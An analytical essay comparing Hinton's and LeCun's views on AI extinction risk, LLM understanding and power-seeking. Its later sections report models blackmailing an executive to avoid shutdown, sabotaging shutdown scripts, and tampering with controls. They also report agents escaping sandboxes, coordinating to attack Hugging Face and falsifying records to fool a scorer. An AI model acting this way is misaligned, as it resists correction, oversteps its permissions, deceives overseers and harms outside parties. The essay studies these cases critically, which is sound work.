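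Huang's complaint that the estimate is unscientific is stronger, and Hinton, who calls his own figure "a wild guess", has largely conceded it. Insurers can estimate the chance of a fire from records of past fires, but there is no record of species that built something cleverer than themselves, so Hinton's figure is a degree of belief. However, Huang did not show that the lack of a method favours a low number. Nobody has measured the risk to be negligible either, so "zero concerns" is as unscientific as an estimate of 10 per cent.

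Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October. By Constantin's account, he said he was warning of a serious danger, not making a specific forecast. He argued that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a one in ten chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all ...".

Hinton's bus comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks a risk must be probable, or precisely known, before it deserves attention. It doesn't show that the risk is 10 per cent. That was Huang's point, and a passenger who thought the figure was invented would board the bus. The comparison also leaves out what people could lose by not boarding. LeCun expects enormous benefits from AI, so for him refusing it would mean giving them up.

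Bengio argues in Fortune that catastrophes such as extinction are so bad that even a 1 per cent chance is unacceptable. On that view it makes little practical difference whether Hinton believes 20 per cent, 10 per cent or the 1 per cent in the *El País* headline. The difference between 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent does matter, but with eight billion people alive, even a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which a regulator would not ignore. To dismiss the subject altogether, LeCun needs the risk to be as low as that of the asteroid he compares it to, one in a million or below. For that he has to be nearly certain that his assumptions about machines, and about the people who deploy them, are right.

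## Whether language models understand, and how soon machines will surpass people

LeCun's very low estimate of the risk depends partly on his view that LLMs will not lead to machines smarter than people. He is sure such machines will exist, and says in LeCun and Manyika that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. Hinton expects the same, but he thinks LLMs already understand what they read in much the same way people do, and that their successors could surpass people fairly soon.

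### The dates each has given

In May 2023 Hinton wrote on X that he expected machines to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, though "without much confidence". He gave the same range in August 2025, which would mean between 2030 and 2045. LeCun said in October 2024 that the kind of system he had in mind would take years to get working, "if not a decade". A decade from then is 2034, which is within Hinton's range, so their timelines alone do not show which of them is alarmed.

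Their dates depend on different conditions, though. LeCun's depends on "a few conceptual breakthroughs" not yet made, so it could easily be delayed. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end at the RAISE conference in July 2026. Hinton thinks that more of what already works might be enough for machines to surpass people. If Hinton is right, the chatbots on sale now are early versions of the dangerous machine and their faults are evidence about it, whereas on LeCun's view they are a different kind of machine.

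### The exchange of 25 November 2023

In the same week as their quarrel over other experts' opinions, Hinton and LeCun argued on X about whether LLMs understand anything. *Disagreement on LLMs* summarises LeCun's view as being that the models mostly regurgitate their training data, and Hinton's as being that they have a deeper understanding of the world. Marcus says LeCun argued exactly as Marcus himself does, that LLMs approximate well when they have vast amounts of data but understand superficially at best. Marcus thought LeCun had won, and wrote in his account from that week that Hinton had no real argument about understanding, "just an intuition".

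That verdict is unfair, because Hinton does have an argument. But he and LeCun mean different things by "understand". Hinton means that a network has internal features that capture what a sentence is about, well enough to handle new sentences. LeCun also requires a grasp of the physical world good enough to predict what an action will do. A system could therefore pass Hinton's test and fail LeCun's. In a later panel discussion with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun's short answer on whether LLMs understand was "sort of", according to Thoughtful Technologist.

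Researchers in the field did not agree on what "understanding" meant either. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a heated argument over whether the models understand language, or the situations it describes, "in any important sense". In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

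### Hinton's argument from prediction

Critics call chatbots "glorified autocomplete". Hinton replied in November 2023 that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what came before, so training a network to do it forces the network to understand. Gelman (2023) quotes this reply to dispute it in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*.

To predict the next token well, a network has to represent a prompt by features the prompt shares with others. It can't look up what came next last time, because almost every long prompt is new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

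Hinton showed how this could happen in the mid-1980s, with a network small enough to inspect. He drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each, and wrote out their relationships as 104 three-word facts such as "Colin, father, James". The network received the first two words and had to produce the third. Each name passed through a layer of only six units, too few to give every person a separate unit. After Hinton had trained the network on 100 of the facts, units in that layer encoded a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which appeared in the input. The network got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another. Hinton regards LLMs as descendants of this network, and he thinks that understanding consists of such features and their interactions, in people too.

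As evidence that LLMs can reason with their features, Hinton told the television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 about a puzzle he had given GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the puzzle, a house has white, blue and yellow rooms, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade.

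The word "forces" is the weak step in the argument, because a network might predict well from features that have little to do with what the words are about. Researchers have tested this in small models where they know the facts behind the sequences. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported good evidence for Hinton's view in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They found the state of each square encoded inside the network, and when they altered the encoding, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

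Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result with a network trained on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67. So training on prediction can produce a real model of what lies behind the data, or a sloppy substitute that passes ordinary tests. LeCun makes a similar complaint about LLMs. He says a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" on questions it wasn't trained on, and that a long tail of these remains however many questions developers train it on.

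Gelman, a statistician, objects instead to how Hinton describes people. He thinks Hinton describes chatbots fairly but fails to separate people's associative thinking, which does resemble autocomplete, from their logical reasoning. Gelman admits that he does a lot of his own work by something like autocomplete. On his account, a chatbot could match much of what people say without reasoning logically as they do. This objection was stronger in 2023, when most chatbots answered immediately, than after models began to write out and check long chains of reasoning.

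### Stored weights and invented memories

In his Toronto talk that autumn, Hinton also disputed the idea that LLMs paste together text from the web. He said they can't be doing that because they store no text: "They're storing these weights."

This doesn't follow, because a compressed music file contains no sound and still reproduces the song. Marcus points to the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, which listed a hundred cases of ChatGPT reproducing long stretches of the paper's articles from short prompts. He also points to a field of research on memorisation, some of the best of it by Nicholas Carlini at Google, Hinton's former employer.

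The limit on how much a model can memorise, however, favours Hinton. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained a model of that size, Llama 3, on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even if it stored nothing else, it could keep only about one part in 1,900 of that text. Compression might raise that share several times over, but the model would still have to produce most of its answers by some means other than recall.

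Hinton compares the falsehoods that chatbots produce to human memory, which rebuilds events rather than replaying them. One of his examples is John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, who testified about White House meetings without knowing that there were tapes. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared Dean's testimony with the tapes and found that he got the details of many conversations wrong but was right about the cover-up. Gary Marcus replies that people rarely invent things wholesale. ChatGPT once claimed that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta, possibly because an illustrator named Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus adds that similar errors can come from quite different mechanisms. Dean's case shows that a mind can confabulate and still understand, so a false answer doesn't prove that a chatbot understands nothing, though the case is not evidence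 that the chatbot does understand.

### What text leaves out

LeCun's main argument is that people and animals learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting in it, and that nobody ever wrote this knowledge down. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that an LLM trains on about 10¹³ tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks the figures and finds them reasonable. At about two bytes a token, the training text comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much.

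In the later discussion with Brown, LeCun estimated that the child and the LLM each receive about 10¹⁴ bytes of data. He had cut his estimate for the optic nerves to a tenth of his earlier figure, and training sets had grown. His argument is weaker without the fiftyfold gap, but it still applies because the child needs only four years to receive that much data.

Counting bytes also exaggerates what eyes contribute, since most of the bytes nearly repeat those from the moment before. Children blind from birth receive none of this data and grow up no less intelligent. But they touch things, move about and learn what follows from their actions, so their case fits LeCun's emphasis on acting in the world better than his byte count.

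In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a household robot that can do a task it never trained for. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes him as concluding that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard. On 30 November, IT之家 reported him as saying that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. That may well be true, but developers now train leading models on pictures and video too. LeCun himself said in Seoul that LLMs capture the knowledge in "text, images and video", according to Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. He still thinks they have no reliable grasp of cause and effect.

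### Planning and compounding errors

LeCun's second argument is about how LLMs produce their answers. A system with a world model can predict the results of its actions, so it can try out sequences of actions in advance and choose one that leads to the goal. An LLM emits one token after another, without searching among alternatives. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports both of LeCun's complaints, that LLMs don't reliably understand physical laws and that they can't predict the results of their actions.

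In lectures from early 2023 LeCun added that errors compound. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n the number of tokens. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is error-free 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is error-free about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

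The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error, whatever came before, and that a model can never correct an error. If a model that has gone wrong can instead get back on track with probability r at each token, its chance of being on track over a long answer settles at r/(e + r), which doesn't depend on n. With e at 1 per cent and r at 10 per cent, that chance is 91 per cent, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million.

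A system can also succeed more often by making several attempts and checking them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 37 per cent chance of success per attempt, ten attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer, but the system needs a way to identify it. A computer can check a program by running it and a formal proof by verifying each step. LeCun makes the same point in LeCun and Manyika, contrasting programs and proofs with most other outputs, which people have to rate. He calls generating many answers and choosing the best a "very primitive" kind of search, and says that systems which do it are no longer pure LLMs.

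So the formula is a fair description of a model that writes straight through without revising. By 2026 the leading models didn't work like that, because developers had added search and checking to LLMs. They did this without the redesign LeCun said was necessary, though he can say that the need for these additions confirms his diagnosis.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun spent more than a decade trying to make networks learn about the world by predicting video, and was surprised when the same approach worked for text first. A network can give every possible next token a probability, but it can't do this for every possible next video frame. Some developers cut frames into small squares and treat them like words, which in his view doesn't work very well, because most of the detail in the next frame is unpredictable.

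LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next video frame instead of the frame itself. He compares this to astronomy. The planets seem to move backwards across the sky at times, and their paths are hard to predict until one describes them as orbits around the Sun.

1. The developers split a video into a part the network sees, x, and a part it must predict, y, such as the next second.
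2. A network called an encoder turns each part into a list of numbers, s(x) and s(y), which can leave out detail.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes s(x) and, in a full world model, an action a. It outputs a guess, ŝ(y).
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between ŝ(y) and s(y).

If the encoder gives the same numbers for every video, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing, a failure LeCun calls collapse. One remedy is to produce s(y) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training error does not adjust directly. Another is to penalise the encoder whenever its outputs vary too little.

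To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal. It searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted result comes closest to the goal, carries out the first action, then repeats the process with a new camera image. LeCun would build his safety constraints into the same search.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, shows how far this work had got while LeCun was there. Its developers trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, then on under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model then controlled arms in two laboratories that it had no data from. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent, taking about 16 seconds to plan each action. This is impressive after so little training on robots, though the model still failed too often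 to be trusted with fragile objects.

*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes the newest result, a study from 29 October 2026 by LeCun and the computer scientist Randall Balestriero. They report that a small model with the right data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. This supports LeCun's claim that scale is a poor substitute for the right training, but it doesn't show that the small model can do more. The large model's representation may be good enough for its purposes.

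AMI Labs may combine the two approaches. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reports that Quentin Garrido, a researcher there, proposed joining a world model to a vision-language-action model, which chooses movements quickly, and cited a case in which 70 per cent of tasks succeeded. Developers usually build vision-language-action models on top of language models. If a hybrid of this kind outperforms the alternatives, LeCun will have been right that LLMs needed a world model but wrong to call them a dead end.

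### LeCun's predictions and what happened

LeCun's clearest failed prediction came in January 2022, when he told Fridman that no text explains that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, ChatGPT could say what would happen to the object.

LeCun's comparisons with animals are harder to assess. In June 2023 he said AI had not reached the intelligence of a dog, and in October 2024 that it was "dumber than a cat", which led to a long discussion on Leiter Reports (*AI is “dumber than a cat”*, 2024). The comparison is true of some abilities, such as judging a jump onto a shelf, and absurd for others, such as writing a program, so it is very little help in judging how far machines are from overtaking people.

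In May 2024 LeCun made a more testable claim, telling the *Financial Times* that LLMs could not reason "in any reasonable definition of the term" or plan hierarchically, by breaking a goal into smaller ones (quoted on Slashdot). In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with written proofs, enough for a gold medal. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Finding a result that mathematicians had missed for eighty years is reasoning by any ordinary standard, even if solving Olympiad problems might only require recombining familiar tricks.

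Long tasks test a model's ability to plan. METR found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks models could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by the time a skilled person would need, and the best model then managed tasks of about an hour. By late 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more. No system could do that if its errors compounded as the formula implies, or if it couldn't divide a job into parts.

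Two of LeCun's predictions are still open. In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use LLMs of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two years later, all the leading systems still used them that way. He also told the audience of the Brown discussion that an LLM would never clear a table and load a dishwasher. This second prediction is the better test because it is about the physical world and anyone can judge the result.

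By October 2026 LeCun had narrowed his claim. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, he said in Seoul that AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. IT之家 reports that he explained the exception by saying code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, while the world mostly doesn't. This doesn't easily account for new theorems, since the next line of a proof that nobody has found can't be predicted from anything people have written. The better explanation for AI's success in these fields is that a machine can check the results and learn from millions of attempts.

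The exception is also important because researchers use mathematics and software to build AI systems. If LLMs, which LeCun calls a dead end, are good at both, they could help find the conceptual breakthroughs he says are missing, and his alternative might arrive sooner as a result.

It would be strong evidence against LeCun's view if a general-purpose LLM loaded the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen, or if LLMs made a series of discoveries in subjects such as history, where computers can't check the answers. Hinton's view would be weakened if LLMs kept improving for years only where answers can be checked automatically, or if world models overtook them with a small fraction of the data. As of late 2026, the evidence favours Hinton on reasoning and LeCun on robots.

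### Consciousness

Besides saying that LLMs understand, Hinton thinks people should take their mental lives seriously, according to WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. When the broadcaster Andrew Marr asked him in January 2025 whether consciousness had perhaps already arrived inside AI, he said yes. He argued that you would stay conscious if a surgeon replaced one of your brain cells with a device that behaved identically, and that the same would hold for each cell replaced after that. LeCun's answer for LLMs is "absolutely not", though he expects machines with new architectures to be conscious eventually.

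Hinton's thought experiment gives some reason to think that a machine could be conscious. It doesn't show that an LLM is, because an LLM isn't a cell-by-cell copy of a brain. The argument over extinction doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not it experiences anything, and the danger from a machine comes from its ability to predict, plan and act.

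### What a later date would change

In Seoul, LeCun said that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. He added that present systems aren't clever enough to control people. If he is right about the pace, engineers will see weaker versions of a dangerous machine first and can correct the design.

More time lowers the risk only as far as people use it well. Suppose, for illustration, that the first machines to surpass people would have a 20 per cent chance of escaping control if they arrived today, and that each decade of research halves it. A delay of twenty years would reduce the chance to 5 per cent, which is a large improvement but still 500 times the 0.01 per cent attributed to LeCun. If the machine also has a new architecture, as he expects, some of the research on LLMs won't apply to it, and engineers will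 have only part of the delay to study the actual design.

Systems can also do harm long before they match people at everything. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although they could not do a physical chore like clearing a table. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun says such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Even by his account, the agents understood computers well enough to escape their sandboxes.

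## Whether a more intelligent machine would seek control

LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people one day, so the limits of language models can't be his only reason for being confident that AI won't cause human extinction. He also thinks that a more intelligent machine would have no wish to rule people. Hinton thinks it might take control without any such wish, because control is useful for getting other things done.

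### "A projection of human nature"

LeCun gave his reason in Paris in June 2023, at the event where he called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". The idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", he told the BBC, according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He had set out the reasoning in 2019, in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article for *Scientific American* with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and he has repeated it in interviews since. It has three premises:

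1. The wish to dominate is a product of evolution in social species, whose members compete for rank.
2. Intelligence does not produce that wish. LeCun and Zador wrote that it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do, and LeCun often adds that the cleverest people seldom hold power.
3. Machines do not evolve, so they will have only the drives that their designers give them.

He concludes that a machine would try to take over only if somebody designed it to.

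LeCun's first premise is plausible, although his favourite example is imperfect. He points to orangutans, which are clever, mostly solitary and, he says, uninterested in dominating anyone, but adult males compete for dominance over an area.

The second premise is weaker if LeCun means it as a claim about who gets power. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish politicians with the rest of the population, using tests that men took at military conscription. The politicians scored clearly above average. Differences among people are also a poor guide to what happens between species. Gorillas survive only where people let them, though hardly anyone has ever wanted to dominate them. People took over their habitat because they wanted timber, farmland and minerals.

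In Paris, LeCun also said that people could always switch an AI off and would not build one they knew was unsafe, as Taylor reports. He compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers eventually made jets very safe. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI under proper safety standards was safer than building a jet, according to iNews24.

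The jet comparison leaves out that airliners became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, including two in 1954 in which the fuselage of a Comet broke up in the air. Hinton doubts that people could learn from an AI takeover in this way. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the *Guardian* in the interview that Constantin reports.

*Munk AI debate*, a critical review of a 2023 public debate in which LeCun took part, finds a related confusion in his suggestion that AI posed no existential risk because people would solve the problem. The review compares this to an outsider saying that fire rarely spreads through a modern city. The statement is reasonable, but the outsider is safe only because the fire chief treats fire as a serious danger all the time.

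### Hinton's argument from subgoals

Hinton's argument starts from what makes an agent useful. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, which it chooses itself.

1. A useful agent must be able to form subgoals. Hinton's usual example is a journey: anyone who wants to reach another continent must first get to an airport.
2. More control helps with almost any goal.
3. A capable agent will discover this.
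4. A system better than people at persuasion will be hard to stop.

If all four premises are true, a capable agent given a harmless task has a reason to gain control and may be able to keep it. The argument doesn't assume that the agent wishes to dominate, so Hinton's conclusion could still follow even if LeCun is right about evolution, orangutans and clever people.

Some mathematics supports the second premise. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options open. Suppose that switching an agent off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If each goal gives the ten outcomes random values, the best outcome is one of those nine for 90 per cent of goals, so the agent does better by staying on. With n outcomes available to a running agent, the share is n/(n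 + 1). The theorem doesn't show that real systems behave this way, because developers don't choose goals at random and training rarely produces a perfect strategy.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's own illustration, which he gave to the *Atlantic* in September 2026. He imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people had wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in.

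This example partly supports LeCun's position, since it implies that more intelligence would prevent the crudest disasters. But an agent can understand what people meant without being built to act on it. Hinton said that if AI's main concern were people's well-being, making it more intelligent might make people safer, but at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". He also expected that a system much smarter than people would quite often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

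Taking control in this way need not kill anyone. Hinton said in the same interview that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it. His argument for extinction needs a further step, which he described to Channel 4 News in November. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports him saying that such a system could easily get rid of people if it "saw us as an obstacle to getting what it wanted". That step needs separate support, because many tasks would give a machine no reason to regard people as an obstacle once it was in charge.

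Hinton defended the premise that AI systems could manipulate people into acting for them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference in May 2023. He said the systems would have learned how from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, so a machine that couldn't pull a lever could get a person to pull it. An off switch would then be little use, because the machine could talk its operator out of pressing it.

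### Instructions, subgoals and drives

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a booking website running. There is a probability q that an operator will switch the agent off. The site stays up with probability a if the agent is on, and b if it is off. If the agent leaves the switch alone, the site stays up with probability (1 − q)a + qb. If it disables the switch, the probability is a. By disabling the switch it therefore gains

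a − [(1 − q)a + qb] = q(a − b)

Suppose a site is up 99 per cent of the time with an agent running it and 50 per cent without the agent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent will be shut down, disabling its off switch raises the site's expected uptime by 4.9 percentage points. An agent whose only goal is to keep the site up will disable the switch, even though nobody told it to and it has no feelings about being off.

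An observer who sees only that an agent has disabled a switch can't tell why. To find out, the observer has to change the situation and see whether the behaviour stops.

| Why the agent disables the switch | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| An instruction: the company told it to let nobody turn it off | Withdrawing the instruction |
| A subgoal: the site is more likely to fail when the agent is off | A replacement that runs the site equally well, which makes b equal to a and the gain zero |
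| A drive: the agent puts a value on staying on, whatever its task | Nothing about the task, since the agent would do the same with no site to run |

LeCun's first two premises are reasons to doubt that machines will have a drive to seek control for its own sake. They don't affect the argument that a machine would seek control as a subgoal, because that argument rests on the machine having a task and on control making it more likely to complete that task.

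LeCun's third premise is a sufficient reply to Hinton if it is true and covers subgoals as well as drives. If designers give the agent a penalty c for interfering with the switch, and c is larger than q(a − b) in every situation the agent meets, it will leave the switch alone. Whether engineers can reliably build in such a penalty is a separate dispute about LeCun's guardrail objectives.

LeCun relied on this premise when he debated the subgoal argument on Facebook in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied that such subgoals would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to design superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". So he denied that competent people would build a machine with a badly specified goal, but not that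 such a goal could lead a machine to resist being switched off.

### Competition among AI systems

Hinton has a second argument for the same conclusion. In it, he accepts LeCun's view that machines lack the wish to dominate because they didn't evolve, but replies, in effect, that they could start to evolve. In lectures in 2023 and 2024, he imagined several superintelligent systems competing for computing power. The ones that grabbed more of it and protected themselves better would grow and spread, and the others would fall behind. Machines would then be evolving, with the same results as for "jumped-up chimpanzees" like people.

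Selection of this kind can be quick. Suppose one copy in a million protects itself, and such copies multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest, so that their ratio to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1 in each round of copying. After about 145 rounds, they are half the total. If they multiply twice as fast as the rest, it takes about 20 rounds.

However, people currently do the copying. Developers decide which models to keep, customers decide which to pay for, and both generally prefer a system that follows instructions. Breeders turned wolves into dogs in a similar way, by selecting for tameness. Hinton's second route therefore requires either that AI systems spread without people's permission or that people select them for something, such as success in business or war, that happens to go with self-protection.

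LeCun argues that good people will also have powerful AI and will use it to stop bad AI. *Munk AI debate* objects that this assumes somebody has already worked out how to build a powerful AI that behaves well. If nobody has, good people will have no powerful AI they can trust to stop the bad ones.

Hinton raised a different difficulty at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports him as saying that a cyberattacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. If defenders stop 99.9 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. LeCun could fairly answer that one successful attack is not a takeover. The asymmetry is decisive only if a single success has an effect that nobody can undo. Banks, for example, lose money to fraud every day but carry on because they notice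 the losses and recover.

### Tests of self-preservation

Since 2025 researchers have been testing whether existing models act to protect themselves. The best-known test is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario the model read that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

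In some runs the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, and many still resorted to blackmail. By the test in the table, that looks more like a drive than a subgoal. It could also be imitation, since models are trained on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that AI had tried to blackmail a human researcher who threatened its task, though the victim in this experiment was fictional.

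Critics reasonably call the scenario contrived, since it put a threat, a secret and a deadline in front of the model and left it few options besides blackmail. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The difference may arise partly because a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but it means that the headline rates are not estimates of how often a working system would blackmail someone.

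Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of easy maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. That fell to 7 of 100 when the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then argued that o3 was trying to follow conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. When they told the model plainly that shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. Palisade later tested more models with clearer wording and reported that some still interfered with shutdown, in up to 97 per cent of runs. So ambiguous instructions explain much of the first result but probably not all of the later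 ones.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tried to remove these weaknesses in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven ordinary office jobs, such as finishing an analysis before a computer was due to shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules, such as tampering with the shutdown controls. Each model attempted eight versions of every job, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers judged each run by what the agent had changed on the computer.

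The models took the forbidden shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

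This is better evidence than the blackmail scenario, and parts of it support each man's position. Models broke the rules more when breaking them was the only way to succeed, as Hinton's argument from subgoals predicts. But even then, they stayed within the rules in the large majority of runs, and when the official procedure was available, they finished the job 98.9 per cent of the time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that a model can take a shortcut without planning strategically against people. The experiment can't show how a much more capable system would behave, which is what worries Hinton.

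### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be closed. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The models got out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI described their actions as unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the tests.

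METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The coordination surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had assumed a few agents had broken out separately.

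Cotra found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. Early accounts described the motive as stealing answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* still does. About 7 per cent of the records that the investigators studied contained false entries, in which an agent pretended to do one thing and did another.

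Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other systems, and Meta reported that an agent had hacked into another organisation in early August, according to Egan. That week Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people without being prompted to. METR has documented dozens more cases across the major companies, The Decoder reports.

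### How LeCun and Hinton read the incidents

LeCun blames the engineers for building the sandboxes badly and says the agents only did what they were asked to do. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that the guardrails it uses on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That also gives some support to LeCun's idea of automated policing, although the guardrails were not turned on during the incident.

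The claim that the agents did as they were asked is much harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to exploit flaws in particular pieces of software, not to contact one another, attack another company or falsify their records. In the terms of the website example, breaking into Hugging Face was a subgoal, not an instruction. LeCun is right that the incident can be explained without malice or a lust for power, but Hinton never said otherwise. He argues that an agent can cause harm while pursuing the task it was given, as these agents did.

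Hinton sees the incidents as a sign of what is coming. In August he called them "somewhat scary" and said that smarter agents would have more complex intentions and be better able to escape. Egan reports that he didn't believe people could keep control by "just outthinking them". On 12 October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was only science fiction, according to iNews24. The next day the *Guardian* published Hinton's reminder that people had once called rogue agents science fiction too. Rogue agents have now appeared, though no AI has taken over the world.

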